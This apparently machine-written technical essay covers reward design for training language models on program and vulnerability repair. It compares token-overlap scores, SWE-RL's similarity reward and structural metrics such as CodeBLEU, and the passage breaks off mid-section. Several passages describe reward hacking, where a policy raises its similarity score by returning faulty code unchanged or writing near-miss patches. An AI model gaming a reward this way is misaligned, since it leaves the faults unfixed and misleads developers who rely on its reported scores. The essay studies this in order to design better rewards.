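# Rewarding code patches by structure and meaning instead of token overlap: reward design for program repair, and how such rewards are gamed

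## The repair task and what a reward must tell apart

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in source code. A repair system takes faulty code, often with a hint about the fault's location or type, and produces a proposed change called a patch. When the fault is a security weakness, researchers call the task vulnerability repair. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sorts 66 repair systems built on large language models by where the ability to repair resides: in model weights adapted to the task, in the prompt, in a workflow fixed by the designer, or in choices the model makes as it runs. Adapting the weights requires training, and reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every patch the model proposes. Ideally, the reward would measure whether the patch removes the fault and breaks nothing else. Checking this often takes too much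 work, so a measure that is easier to compute is used instead.

A small C function shows the task. It copies `n` bytes of text into fresh memory.

```c
char *copy_name(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char *buf = malloc(n + 1);
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    buf[n] = '\0';
    return buf;
}
```

The call to `malloc` requests a block of memory and returns `NULL`, a pointer to nothing, when no block is available. In that case `memcpy` writes through the null pointer and the program crashes. A developer would add a check:

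```diff
     char *buf = malloc(n + 1);
+    if (buf == NULL)
+        return NULL;
     memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

Real fixes are often small, and many only add code. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) shows the repair of CVE-2017-6435, a publicly registered vulnerability, where developers added a null check before an unprotected `memcpy`. In the paper's collection of vulnerable C and C++ functions, developers fixed 39.6% of the null-pointer faults by only adding code. The median fix changes two statements, or 7.8% of a function.

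Each separate edited region of a patch is called a hunk. The patch above has one hunk, but it would have two if the developer also had to change a clean-up routine further down the file. More hunks make the task harder. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, tested 13 models and agents. On average, they repaired 25.3% of the single-hunk cases and 15.4% of the two-hunk cases, and the best repaired 23.0% of all cases. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 71.6% on the same benchmark with a newer model, though the two studies may not have used identical settings.

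The reference patch, also called the oracle or gold patch, is the fix that a human developer wrote. Training treats it as the model answer, but developers often bundle a security fix with refactoring or new features in a single commit. Wei and colleagues had four security researchers cut 1,000 developer patches down to the lines that remove the vulnerability, and a review by eight senior experts led to revisions in 103 of them. Ouchebara and Dupont cite manual audits of older datasets, which found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, and 52% of those in CVEfixes, were labelled correctly. Any score that measures closeness to the reference is affected by such errors.

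### Training on the reference patch

The simplest way to use reference patches is supervised fine-tuning. Engineers take a model that already writes code and continue its training on pairs of faulty code $x$ and reference patch $y$. The model reads and writes code as tokens, short pieces such as `if`, `(` or `buf`, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. The training loss, known as cross-entropy, adds up how improbable the model found the reference's own tokens:

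$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, which training adjusts to reduce $L$. Under this loss, only the reference text counts as right. After `if (`, the reference patch above continues with `buf`. If a model puts half its probability on `buf` and half on `!`, the start of the equally good `if (!buf)`, its loss at that position is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss would be the same if the second half were on a token that makes no sense. Since probabilities sum to one, pulling the model towards the reference's wording also pulls it away from every other way to write the fix.

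Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2022) illustrate this complaint with measured losses in *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation*. In their example, a developer fixed a bug in a Java mathematics library by changing `-dim / 2` to `-0.5 * dim`. The candidate `-d * dim` does not compile, because no variable `d` exists, but it differs from the developer's fix in only one token and its loss was 0.1157. The candidate `-dim / 2d`, where `2d` is Java notation for 2 as a floating-point number, behaves the same as the developer's fix. It differs in three tokens and its loss was 0.4224, so training on this loss favours the candidate that does not compile.

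Their answer was RewardRepair, which alternates token-level training with steps that use a compiler and tests. In each of these steps, the model writes a patch, and four checks run in order until one fails. The patch must differ from the faulty code, compile, pass the developers' tests, and pass further tests that a tool generated from the developer's fixed version. The outcome sets a reward $R$: −0.4 for returning the faulty code unchanged, −0.2 for a patch that does not compile, 0.2 for one that only compiles, 0.4 for one that also passes the developers' tests, and 0.6 for one that passes everything. RewardRepair then multiplies the token-level loss by $1 - R$.

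The reward therefore rescales the old loss rather than replacing it. In the Java example, the equivalent patch would at best earn 0.6 and end with a loss of 0.4 × 0.4224 = 0.169. The patch that fails to compile would end with 1.2 × 0.1157 = 0.139. The gap shrinks greatly, but the broken patch still has the lower loss. The measured benefit was also modest. The model correctly repaired 193 of 901 bugs in four Java benchmarks with token-level training alone, and 207 with the added steps. Scarce data may be part of the reason, because only 123 bugs met all the conditions for compiling and testing, while the token-level training used about 3.5 million patches.

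More recent evidence on fine-tuned models supports the same conclusion. In *SeCuRepair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) renamed local variables in vulnerable functions, which doesn't change the code's behaviour, and ran existing fine-tuned repair models on the renamed versions. The models failed to produce valid patches in 40 to 70% of cases. One model correctly fixed a function containing a variable named `plenbytes` but failed when the variable was renamed `nbytes`. This is good evidence that the models depend on surface wording, but it doesn't show that the training loss is the cause, since a narrow training set could produce the same dependence.

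### Training on a score

Reinforcement learning drops the fixed target text. The model now serves as a policy, meaning a source of candidate patches: $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes patch $y$ for faulty code $x$. Training repeats a short cycle. The policy samples some patches, a reward function gives each a number, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring patches more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. *BoostAPR* (2026) states the goal for program repair as

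$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\mathcal{E}(x, y)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of bugs and $\mathcal{E}(x, y)$ is the success of the patched program when it runs. In words: choose the weights so that a sampled patch works as often as possible. A correct fix in unusual wording loses nothing under this goal. If the reward measures something other than success, that freedom lasts only as far as the reward allows it.

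Much recent work performs the update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For one prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then receives an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

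The update weights every token of answer $i$ by the answer's advantage $A_i$. Suppose the policy samples four patches and two of them pass all tests, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the working patches an advantage of +1 and the failing ones −1. To keep the policy from changing too fast, a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the starting model.

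Under this formula, if all patches in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning, even if all of its patches are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about reward functions that give most samples the same score. This is a reason to prefer graded scores such as similarity, which rarely tie. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.98, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.96 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0. A similarity score that differs only in the second decimal place can therefore affect training as strongly as a pass or fail from real tests, so it matters a lot whether those small differences favor the better patches.

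### Why similarity stands in for correctness

Running the patched program gives the most direct reward, but for vulnerabilities it requires much more than source code. In one executable benchmark described in *PatchBench* (2026), each task comes with a reproducible vulnerable codebase, a report from a sanitizer (a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs), an input that triggers the fault, and commands that validate the patch. The makers of most large collections instead followed links from public vulnerability records to the commits that fixed them and saved the functions before and after. *GraftyVul* (2026) observes that even the curated collections of this kind provide no way to build the software or confirm that anyone could exploit the flaw. Wei and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks lists 5,365 cases in CVEfixes and 12,000 in PatchDB, both without tests, and 79 in Vul4J,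 a Java collection with tests for security and ordinary function.

Adding tests afterwards is slow. Of Wei and colleagues' 1,000 vulnerabilities, 442 had a public exploit test and 558 did not. The team allowed two hours for each vulnerability. They got 192 of the public tests to run, and many of the other attempts failed because nobody had fully recorded the required environment. They wrote working exploits from scratch for 38 of the remaining 558, which gave them 230 usable cases in total. Tests also become harder to add over time because build tools and dependencies change, as *ARVO* (2026) points out. *ARVO* is also the best evidence that the shortage is not absolute, since it collects C and C++ vulnerabilities that researchers can rebuild and trigger, and Wei and colleagues count 5,001 cases in it. The shortage is worst outside such collections. It affects new reports too, since Tran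 and colleagues note that developers often have to repair a flaw without any exploit test.

When a repair task has no tests, it usually still has a reference patch. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) classifies vulnerability repair as a task with limited or no execution. It recommends similarity to the reference as the reward, but warns that such a score is no evidence of correctness. SWE-RL, for example, compares the generated patch with the reference as strings, while SeCuRepair (Yang and colleagues) also compares their structure, data flow and control flow. Such scores are proxy rewards, used in training because the real goal, a correct fix, is too hard to measure.

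Designers often describe structural scores as semantic, meaning that they measure what code does rather than how it reads. No score can measure this perfectly. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Behaving exactly like the developer's fixed version is such a property. Many individual cases are still easy, and a simple tool can establish that `!buf` and `buf == NULL` agree in C. But any reward function that gives an answer for every patch will sometimes accept code that behaves differently from the reference or reject code that behaves the same. Tests have the same limitation, since they cover only the inputs that somebody tried.

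Equivalence to the reference also differs from correctness. A patch that logs a message before returning `NULL` behaves differently from the reference but may be acceptable. A patch equivalent to an incomplete reference is itself incomplete.

### Four patches and their scores

A reward for program repair has to handle at least four kinds of patch, and the function at the start can illustrate all of them. That function has 53 tokens with the developer's check in place. The table shows how many of those tokens occur in the same order in each candidate, which is about the simplest text score possible. For the last column, the four candidates form one GRPO group with that score as the reward.

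| Candidate | Change to the function | Fault removed? | Tokens matched | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | `if (buf == NULL) return NULL;` | yes | 53 | +1.00 |
| Equivalent, different text | `if (buf != NULL) { … }` around the two writes | yes | 49 | −0.14 |
| Near miss | `if (src == NULL) return NULL;` | no | 52 | +0.71 |
| No change | none | no | 44 | −1.57 |

A perfect judge would give the two working patches +1 and the others −1. Token matching gives the near miss a large positive score, although it checks the wrong pointer and the program still crashes, and gives the equivalent fix a slightly negative one. Comparing only the changed lines would not help with this pair, because the near miss would match eight of the nine added tokens and the equivalent fix only five. The example is tiny and its near miss was chosen to be difficult, but Wei and colleagues warn of both errors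 in real evaluations, where a patch can resemble the developer's and leave the vulnerability open, or look quite different and close it.

Ye and colleagues found that neural repair models regularly returned the faulty code unchanged as their patch, which is why RewardRepair gives that outcome its lowest reward. Faulty code looks very much like correct code, so copying it is often the most probable output. In the table, the unchanged function already matches the reference on 44 of 53 tokens, or 83%.

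The wrong order in the table is mis-measurement, meaning that the score ranks patches wrongly even before any model is trained on it. Scoring a fixed set of patches of known correctness can reveal it. Reward gaming, or reward hacking, occurs during training, when the policy's score rises through behaviour that does not improve the fixes. Suppose a weak policy's repair attempts tend to mangle the function and average 0.70 on the token score. An unchanged copy scores 0.83, so it has a positive advantage in a group of such attempts, and each update makes copying more likely. The average reward climbs towards 0.83 while the policy repairs fewer functions than before.

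Masud and colleagues also separate these two failures, but they link misalignment with similarity rewards and hacking with learned ones, such as a language model's judgement. The copying example suggests that the division is less tidy, because a fixed formula can also be gamed wherever it overrates something the policy can sample. The training algorithm doesn't prevent this, since it treats the reward as correct. *DeepSeekMath* criticizes all the methods it compares on this point, and adds that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning.

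A metric that scores a fixed set of patches correctly may still fail in training, because training shifts the policy towards whatever scores well, which may include patches unlike any in the set. Conversely, a metric can badly misjudge some kind of patch and do little damage, because the policy hardly ever writes that kind.

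## Scoring a patch by its text

The simplest scores compare a patch with its reference as strings of symbols, so they need no parser, compiler or test environment. Work on program repair mostly uses exact match, BLEU and the similarity ratio from Python's standard library.

### Exact match, BLEU and sequence matching

Exact match gives a candidate patch $\hat{y}$ a score of 1 if it is the same as the reference $y$, and 0 otherwise:

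$$\mathrm{EM}(\hat{y}, y) = \mathbf{1}\left[N(\hat{y}) = N(y)\right]$$

Here $N$ stands for normalisation, which removes differences the designer wants to ignore, such as spacing or comments. SWE-bench (2025), the team behind a benchmark of real issues from GitHub projects, published a check of this kind in a post on cheating. The code checks whether a submitted patch contains the reference patch. It drops added lines that hold only a Python comment, compares the hunks file by file, and returns false if the submission leaves out a file that the developer edited.

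If the reference is correct, an exact match is strong evidence of a correct fix. But exact matches almost never occur, which limits their use as a reward. If each sampled patch has probability $p$ of matching the reference exactly, a group of 16 samples contains at least one match with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$, which is 1.6% for $p = 0.001$. GRPO gets no training signal from the other 98% of groups, because every patch in them scores 0.

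BLEU gives partial credit. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced it in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, and asks what fraction of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(c_{\hat{y}}(g),\, c_{y}(g)\right)}{\sum_{g} c_{\hat{y}}(g)}$$

The sums run over the different n-grams $g$ in the candidate, and $c_{\hat{y}}(g)$ and $c_y(g)$ are the number of times $g$ occurs in the candidate and in the reference. Taking the minimum stops a candidate from earning credit by repeating one matching phrase. Since a very short candidate could still have perfect precision, BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty:

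$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-|y|/|\hat{y}|}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

The near-miss patch to `copy_name` checks `src` where the developer checked `buf`, so one of the patched function's 53 tokens is wrong. That token breaks one single-token match, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four, so the precisions are 52/53, 50/52, 48/51 and 46/50. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is 0.951. A short text can easily have no matching run of four tokens, which makes $p_4$ and the whole score zero, so implementations that score single patches usually add a smoothing term.

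The third score comes from `difflib.SequenceMatcher`, a class in Python's standard library. It finds the longest block that two sequences share, then repeats the search in the pieces to the left and right of that block. If the blocks it finds contain $M$ elements in total, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{ratio}(\hat{y}, y) = \frac{2M}{|\hat{y}| + |y|}$$

This score lies between 0 and 1. Because the search chooses one block at a time and does not revisit its choices, the result can depend on the order of the arguments. For example, `tide` against `diet` gives 0.25, while `diet` against `tide` gives 0.5. A reward should therefore always use the same order.

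A second detail, a heuristic that is on by default, can do more damage. According to the Python documentation, if a sequence has at least 200 items, the matcher treats any item whose repeats make up more than 1% of the sequence as "popular" and therefore junk. This makes sense for lines in a file, since a blank line or a lone brace carries little information. But if the items are characters, four occurrences in a 200-character patch are enough, which covers the space and most common letters. The score can then drop for reasons unrelated to the fix. Passing `autojunk=False` turns the heuristic off. The documentation also says that the worst-case running time is quadratic in the length, which matters little for a patch but can matter for whole files.

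The table shows these scores for the four versions of `copy_name`. BLEU and the first ratio compare the whole function, token by token. The last column gives the ratio for the added tokens alone, ignoring indentation.

| Candidate | Fault removed? | Exact match | BLEU | Ratio, whole function | Ratio, added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | yes | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Equivalent, different text | yes | 0 | 0.836 | 0.933 | 0.588 |
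| Near miss | no | 0 | 0.951 | 0.981 | 0.889 |
| No change | no | 0 | 0.800 | 0.907 | 0 |

Every graded score ranks the near miss above the equivalent fix. Changing the formula doesn't help, because the near miss shares more text with the reference. BLEU also scores the equivalent fix only 0.036 higher than the untouched faulty function.

### SWE-RL: similarity as the main reward

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used the `SequenceMatcher` ratio to train a large model on GitHub pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. From about 11 million pull requests, the team selected some 273,000 that changed program code and were linked to an issue describing a bug. Each became a training problem made up of the issue text, the contents of the relevant files, and the merged change as the reference patch.

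If a prompt shows only the files that the developer changed, a model can learn to edit every file it sees. The team therefore used another language model to identify relevant files that the developer had not changed, and added those to the prompt.

The policy first writes out its reasoning and then its edits. Each edit quotes some existing lines and gives the lines that should replace them. The reward has two cases:

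$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the edits have the wrong format} \\ \mathrm{ratio}(\text{predicted patch}, \text{reference patch}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An edit has the wrong format if, for instance, the lines it is supposed to replace are not in the file. The starting model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. It was trained with GRPO for 1,600 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 sampled answers per problem. The policy thus produced about 819,000 patches, none of which were run during training.

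Many real fixes touch several files, so a reward also needs a rule for combining the scores for each file. The public code for Facebook Research's *SWE-RL* (2025) compares the predicted and reference patches separately for each file that either of them edits, gives 0 for a file that only one of them edits, and averages the results. It offers three reward functions that take different inputs. The one used in the paper takes search-and-replace edits, another takes unified diffs (the usual text format for changes, with `+` and `-` before added and removed lines), and a general version takes the old, reference and predicted contents of each file.

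Because the score is averaged over files, a policy that reproduces a one-file fix perfectly but also edits a second file gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, even if the second edit is a harmless correction to a comment. Every file has the same weight, so a one-line change to a header counts as much as forty changed lines in the file containing the fault. Facebook Research warns in the README that refactoring may have introduced differences between the public code and the internal version, so the rule may not exactly match the one used in the training run.

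The most useful experiment for reward design was an ablation that replaced the ratio with exact match and kept the rest of the method the same. A well-formed patch received a reward of 1 if it was identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. The average reward stayed near zero throughout training. The team then gave both models the files that needed editing and counted how many problems each solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues with tests.

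| Model | Edits in the right format | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, similarity ratio | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The exact-match model improved a great deal even though its reward almost never rewarded a fix. Because invalid edits received a penalty of −1, a group with both valid and invalid edits still had different rewards, so the policy learned to write edits that a program could apply. Much of the gain over the starting model therefore probably came from learning the format. The graded score accounts for the remaining 5.8 percentage points, or 29 of the 500 problems. That difference is about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples, so it is decent but not overwhelming evidence for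 graded similarity over all-or-nothing similarity. It doesn't show how similarity compares with test results or with a language model's judgement. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade later compared a language model's judgement with a lexical reward.

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues reported that their model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which they believed was the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Although computing the reward didn't require running code, reaching this result did, because they sampled 500 patches for each problem and selected one partly by running tests. The model also improved on five kinds of task outside the training data, including mathematics and general language understanding, whereas the model from supervised fine-tuning got worse on average. This suggests that training on similarity did more than teach the policy to imitate GitHub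 patches.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability. Its audit of 138 problems that models often failed found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, and that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates the benchmark as flawed. The 41.0% is best read as an early 2025 result. These problems affect the ablation less, because both models started from the same weights and were evaluated on the same tests.

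### Comparing functions or comparing changes

A designer also has to decide which text goes into the formula. The choice can matter more than the formula itself.

If one line of a 50-line function is faulty, the unedited function matches the reference on 49 of 50 lines, so its line-by-line ratio is 2 × 49/100 = 0.98. A policy that repairs the faulty line exactly as the developer did, but also rewrites two other lines in an equivalent way, matches 48 lines and scores 0.96, less than the unedited function, even though its fix works. In general, if a fix replaces a share $m$ of a function, an unedited copy scores $1 - m$. The median fix that Ouchebara and Dupont measured replaced 7.8% of the function, so an unedited copy would score about 0.92.

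The same effect appears on real data in *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmarks for models of code. In its code refinement task, the model receives a faulty Java function and must write the repaired one. The task has two sets, one with functions of up to 50 tokens and one with functions of 50 to 100 tokens. It also has a baseline called "naive copy", which returns the faulty function unchanged.

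| System | BLEU, short functions | Exact match, short | BLEU, longer functions | Exact match, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive copy | 78.06 | 0% | 90.91 | 0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

The table gives BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last three rows are trained neural networks. On the short functions, naive copy has the highest BLEU even though it repairs nothing. On the longer ones, only CodeBERT scores higher, by 0.16 points. BLEU ranks the three trained models in the same order as exact match on both sets, so it is usable for comparing systems that all attempt repairs, but it is misleading when a system leaves the code unchanged.

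Comparing only the changes removes the credit for unchanged code. An unedited function has an empty diff, which shares nothing with the reference diff and scores 0. In the 50-line example, the reference diff has one removed line and one added line. The working patch removes three lines and adds three, including the reference's two, so its ratio is 2 × 2/(2 + 6) = 0.5, now well above the unedited copy's score. Designers can also penalize unchanged code, and SWE-RL's public code rejects an edit whose replacement is identical to the original lines.

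Comparing diffs still scores the near miss above the equivalent fix. If the four `copy_name` candidates form one GRPO group and the reward is the ratio for added tokens, their advantages are +0.98 for the developer's text, −0.08 for the equivalent fix, +0.69 for the near miss and −1.60 for no change. These are almost the same as with whole-function token matching, because the order of the candidates has not changed and GRPO removes the difference in scale. Comparing diffs helps in groups where it changes the order, especially those in which an unedited copy would otherwise outscore clumsy attempts at a repair.

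Scoring diffs also gives credit for unchanged code, because a unified diff normally prints three unchanged lines on each side of an edit. A one-line replacement therefore produces eight lines of code: six of context, one removed and one added. A patch that replaces the right line, however wrong the new code is, shares seven of the eight with the reference and scores 0.875. Some credit for finding the right place is reasonable, since locating the fault is part of the task, but this leaves only an eighth of the scale for the repair itself. Without the context lines, the same patch would score 0.5.

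Layout also becomes more important. The equivalent fix to `copy_name` puts two existing lines inside an `if` block. If the policy indents them, as most programmers would, a line-based diff lists both as removed and added again, although only their leading spaces have changed. Normalising whitespace before computing the diff avoids this in C, but in Python indentation is part of the program's meaning.

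Errors in the reference patch also affect the score more when the scorer compares diffs instead of whole functions. Suppose a developer's commit adds ten lines, two that remove the vulnerability and eight for an unrelated feature. A policy that writes exactly the two necessary lines gets a ratio of 2 × 2/(2 + 10) = 0.33 when the scorer compares added lines. The eight missing lines would lower the ratio less if the scorer compared whole functions, because the code that both versions share would count as matching. A designer who compares diffs therefore has more reason to remove unrelated changes from the reference patches first.

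### The case for token overlap

Despite these faults, token overlap remains attractive because it needs little computation or setup, while the alternatives often need much more. Together AI trained its software agent DeepSWE on test results. Each problem needed its own Docker image, which packages the program with the environment it runs in, and the tests for each patch could run for up to five minutes. If every patch took that long, testing the 819,000 patches from SWE-RL's training would have taken about 68,000 machine-hours. Most tests finish much sooner, but a string comparison usually takes a fraction of a second and needs no environment.

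A similarity reward can also use the many resolved issues that have no tests, provided the merged fix is a reasonable reference. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (2025) reports that only 28.11% of resolved issues had corresponding tests, even in popular projects with more than 500 GitHub stars.

Another advantage is that the same two texts always get the same score. Tests can be flaky, passing on one run and failing on the next, and *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this as a source of noise in the reward. Masud and colleagues note that BLEU does not depend on any model, whereas a neural network's score can change when someone replaces the network. A fixed formula makes training runs easier to reproduce and a bad score easier to trace.

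The last advantage is density, which means that nearly every patch gets a number that looks informative. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that execution-free feedback in general has this advantage, because continuous scores can separate candidates that a pass-or-fail test would treat alike. The SWE-RL ablation is direct evidence that this helps. But density is also a risk when every patch in a group is wrong. Tests would give them all 0, but under a similarity reward one still scores highest, and the update makes that wrong patch more probable. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* raises the same objection to reward models trained on preferences, which learn to rank answers rather than to judge whether any is correct. Moving towards the closest wrong patch may be progress if the policy has just found the right function, but not if that patch already nearly matches the reference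 and still fails.

Researchers used text overlap as a reward well before SWE-RL. Masud and colleagues describe systems from 2018 and 2020 that learned to write descriptions of code and received a BLEU score as the reward for each completed description. They also describe IRCoCo, a code-completion system that trains a second model to predict BLEU and edit similarity, so that the policy gets feedback at each token instead of only at the end. For resolving issues in a repository, Masud and colleagues recommend using test results as the main reward whenever tests exist and adding similarity only as a supplement.

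The strongest recent argument for BLEU comes from outside programming. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested it on general instruction following. When the references came from strong language models, BLEU agreed with human preferences between pairs of answers about as often as strong reward models did. They then used BLEU as the reward to train models with GRPO on instructions where the starting model had low BLEU scores. The resulting models were competitive with ones trained on a reward model's scores across four benchmarks and three starting models, and human judges rated the two kinds of output about equally.

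This is surprising, and it counts against dismissing token overlap as too crude to train on. But it applies only partly to patches, because one wrong token can ruin a patch, as in the near miss. An answer to a general question that shares many phrases with a good answer is likely to be on topic, and a few different words seldom ruin it.

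## Scoring a patch by its syntax tree, data flow and control flow

A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program nest. In `if (p == NULL) return -1;`, the `if` statement contains a condition and a return statement, and the condition contains a comparison. In C, spaces and line breaks do not appear in the tree, and a scorer can also ignore variable names. Comparing trees, or graphs built from them, could therefore credit a correct fix that looks different from the developer's. It could also lower the score of a patch that copies most of the developer's text but uses the wrong variable.

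### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) combined text and structure in one score in *CodeBLEU*. It is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$\mathrm{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\mathrm{BLEU} + \beta\,\mathrm{BLEU}_{\text{keyword}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{Match}_{\text{tree}} + \delta\,\mathrm{Match}_{\text{flow}}$$

The first term is ordinary BLEU on tokens. The second compares only single tokens and gives the programming language's keywords, such as `if` and `return`, five times the weight of other tokens. It is the weighted share of the candidate's tokens that also occur in the reference, multiplied by BLEU's brevity penalty.

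The third term compares syntax trees. A subtree is a node together with everything below it. The scorer lists the subtrees of the reference and computes the share that also occur in the candidate:

$$\mathrm{Match}_{\text{tree}} = \frac{\text{reference subtrees found in the candidate}}{\text{subtrees in the reference}}$$

Ren and colleagues left out the tree's leaves, which hold the names of functions and variables, because this term should measure only structure.

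The fourth term compares data-flow graphs, in which the nodes are variables and the edges show where each value comes from. After `y = x / n`, the value of `y` comes from `x` and `n`. The scorer replaces the variable names with `var_0`, `var_1` and so on, in order of appearance, and ignores their positions in the code. It then computes the share of the reference's data flows that occur in the candidate. If a patch adds a variable that comes first in the graph, every later variable gets a different number, so otherwise identical flows no longer match.

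Two examples from Ren and colleagues show what the structural terms add. In the first, a Java function should return `y`, the mean of an array, but the candidate returns `x`, the running total. BLEU is 95.47 out of 100, and the tree match is 100 because `return x` and `return y` have the same shape. The data-flow graphs differ, however, because the returned value comes from a different variable. In the second example, the candidate is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. BLEU is only 75.71, while the tree and data-flow matches are both 100. With equal weights, CodeBLEU is 88.04.

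Microsoft's public script weights the four terms equally by default, at 0.25 each. After comparing different weights with human judgement, Ren and colleagues recommended 0.1 for each of the two text terms and 0.4 for each of the two structural ones. Ten programmers had rated the output of several models from 1 to 5 on three tasks, one of which was fixing bugs in Java functions. For that task, the weights with the highest reported correlation were 0.4 each for keywords and data flow and 0.1 for the tree. Ren and colleagues suggest that many of the bugs were wrong variable names or keywords, which have little or no effect on the tree match.

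The evidence that CodeBLEU beats BLEU on bug fixing is weak. Ren and colleagues report a correlation with human ratings of 0.979 for CodeBLEU, 0.923 for BLEU and 0.999 for exact match. Each correlation is computed from three points, the average scores of three repair models. Recomputing BLEU's correlation from the paper's averages gives 0.982, slightly higher than CodeBLEU's, so the reported advantage may be an error. The reported correlations for the other two tasks, writing code from a description and translating it between languages, match the paper's averages and favour CodeBLEU by 0.01 and 0.03. But even a perfect correlation between the averages of whole systems would not show that the metric can rank several patches for the same bug, which a GRPO reward has to do.

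### PPOCoder, an early structural reward

Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) put tree match and data-flow match into a training reward in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, PPOCoder, trains models to complete, translate and write programs, so it does not address repair directly. When the model finishes a program, it receives

$$R = R_{\text{compiler}} + R_{\text{tree}} + R_{\text{flow}} - \beta R_{\text{drift}}$$

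The two structural terms measure the share of the reference's subtrees and data-flow edges that the patch matches, as in CodeBLEU. Where there are no tests, the compiler term is +1 if the program compiles and −1 if it does not. Where tests exist, it is +1 for passing all of them, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for a compile error. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as, and it applies at every token, not only the final one.

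Shojaee and colleagues added the structural terms because the compiler's signal arrives only at the end and takes very few values. They tested this on Java-to-Python translation. Training on the compiler signal alone gave a small improvement, adding tree match helped more than adding data-flow match, and using everything worked best. However, they measured improvement by the share of outputs that compile, so the results are good evidence that structural terms help a model write valid code, but little evidence about whether the code does the right thing.

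Their results for code completion are similar. After training, the share of completions that compile rose from 52.1% to 97.7%, but the share identical to the original code stayed at 42.6%, and similarity to the original, measured by character edits, rose by less than one point.

Adding the terms also lets structural similarity outweigh test results. A program that passes every test but matches only 30% of the reference's subtrees and data-flow edges gets 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, before the drift penalty. A program that fails a test but matches 98% of both gets more, −0.3 + 0.98 + 0.98 = 1.66. A designer who has tests should therefore cap the sum of the structural terms at the gap between the rewards for passing and failing.

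### The reward in SeCuRepair

SeCuRepair applies the same kind of reward to vulnerability repair in C and C++, where its training data has no tests. In its first version, from October 2025, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged three terms: BLEU, tree similarity and data-flow similarity. That version has the title *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework*. The version that Yang and colleagues published in 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, adds control flow:

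$$R(\hat{y}, y) = \frac{\mathrm{BLEU} + \mathrm{Sim}_{\text{tree}} + \mathrm{Sim}_{\text{data}} + \mathrm{Sim}_{\text{control}}}{4}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the candidate patch and $y$ is the reference. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so their mean does too. A patch that fails to parse gets 0.

Yang and colleagues kept BLEU to encourage the right keywords and identifiers and to discourage invented ones. Tree similarity and data-flow similarity follow CodeBLEU closely:

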